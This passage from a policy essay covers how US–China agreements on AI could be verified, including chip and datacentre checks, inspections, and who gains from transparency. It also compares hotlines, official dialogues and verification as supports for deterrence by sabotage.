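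*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to break it.

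How soon verification could start depends on the method. Counting chips and stationing inspectors in datacentres needs consent but no new technology. Monitoring devices would have to be developed and then tested by experts from both countries. Features built into chips would spread only as new chips replaced old ones, which takes years. Partly for this reason, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025 that the United States and China begin by moving AI chips into monitored facilities. Their rules would apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about as many as two ordinary AI servers hold.

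None of these methods works well for fully automated AI research, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer. A laboratory automates research largely by running many copies of a finished model, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors could distinguish the two only by examining what the models were working on, which is what a company would least like to show. The limits on chips and datacentres that Abecassis favours are much easier to verify.

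Inspections could also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspicious projects, an agency flagged 40 forbidden projects and 95 innocent ones, so only 30 percent of its flags were right. If inspectors visited every flagged site, confirming 95 percent of the forbidden projects and clearing 90 percent of the innocent ones, 38 forbidden projects and nine or ten innocent ones would remain flagged. About 80 percent of the flags would then be right. The threat of sabotage could still deter a rival from seeking a prize worth up to 3.1 times the penalty, compared with 3.5 times without inspections. Waiting for a second intelligence source spared about as many innocent projects but lowered that limit to 1.75 times.

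A refusal to admit inspectors is good evidence of a forbidden project only if innocent projects let them in. If every forbidden project refused and half of the innocent ones did too, to protect commercial secrets, only 46 percent of refusals would come from forbidden projects.

### Who gains from transparency

In talks about nuclear weapons, Chinese officials have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side. A country with a large arsenal loses little by revealing it and may frighten its rivals, while a country with a small one shows an attacker how few weapons it would have to destroy. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said in 2020 that China would gladly join American–Russian arms talks if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

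The same argument applies to AI. China has between a seventh and a ninth of America's computing power, so a full list of its datacentres would show Washington where a few attacks would do the most harm. The list might also reveal banned chips and how they got there, and so prompt tighter controls. China would learn less in return, because American companies already publish a great deal and, as Arnold noted, their security is lax.

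Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July that the AI dialogue was worth having because it gave Washington a view of China's progress. Chow reports that Chu warned that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this would have another reason to say less at the next meeting.

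But secrecy also has disadvantages for the weaker side. The United States is more likely to reach superintelligence first, so China has more to gain from knowing when an American project crosses a red line. Secrecy also makes Chinese capabilities easier to exaggerate, which helps Americans who want to race. China has a stronger reason to refuse to provide a complete list of its sites than to refuse inspections that begin with the largest projects in either country, since most of those are American.

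Americans worry mainly that inspections would enable theft. An inspector who can examine a model could copy it, and one who sees how a laboratory trains its models may learn methods worth more than the chips. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract abilities from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless. Whether or not it is true, few members of Congress would want Chinese inspectors inside an American laboratory soon afterwards.

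Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem using information barriers, devices that measure a warhead and show inspectors only a green or red light, so they can confirm that it is genuine without learning its design. Britain and Norway built a prototype together. A comparable device for AI could check a training run and report only whether it stayed within the rules, but both countries would have to trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Neither government is likely to accept a monitoring chip designed in the other's country, so they would probably have to design it together and let each side take apart randomly chosen copies.

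### What each measure would add to deterrence

Deterrence by sabotage requires each government to know where the red line is, whether anyone has crossed it, whether the threat is real and whether restraint will be rewarded. Hotlines, official dialogues and verification help with these to very different degrees.

| Measure | Where the red line is | Whether anyone has crossed it | Whether the threat is real | Whether restraint will be rewarded |
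|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No | Slightly, by explaining accidents | Carries a warning but can't prove it | Slightly, by preventing mistaken reprisals |
| AI dialogue | Yes, if officials discuss it | No | Slightly | Slightly |
| Human control of military decisions | No | No | Slightly, by making sabotage harder to disown | Slightly |
| Checks on chips and datacentres | Only if the line is a limit on computing power | Yes, for declared sites | Shows which targets are within reach, but not resolve | Yes, by showing that the rival has also stopped |
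| Checks on training | Only if the line is a limit on training | Yes, once the methods work | No | Yes, for training but not for automated research |

The dialogue is the natural place to agree on the red line, but the published agenda doesn't include it. Officials may find the red line awkward to raise, because a government that names the act it would punish with sabotage admits that it plans sabotage. They could avoid this by discussing which kinds of AI research both countries consider dangerous, without stating the consequences.

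Verification would be most useful for showing whether a rival has crossed a red line and whether it is keeping its side of a bargain. It can't show resolve, because inspectors can't measure a government's willingness to risk war. It could also reduce the need for threats, since governments that could see each other holding back would have less reason to prepare an attack.

The incident channel offers less, but the governments could make it useful much sooner. They would need to list a few events that always require an alert, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's networks, and name officials on each side who can answer at any hour without waiting for their leaders to agree on a position. Trump and Xi could settle this when they meet again in Miami in mid-December.
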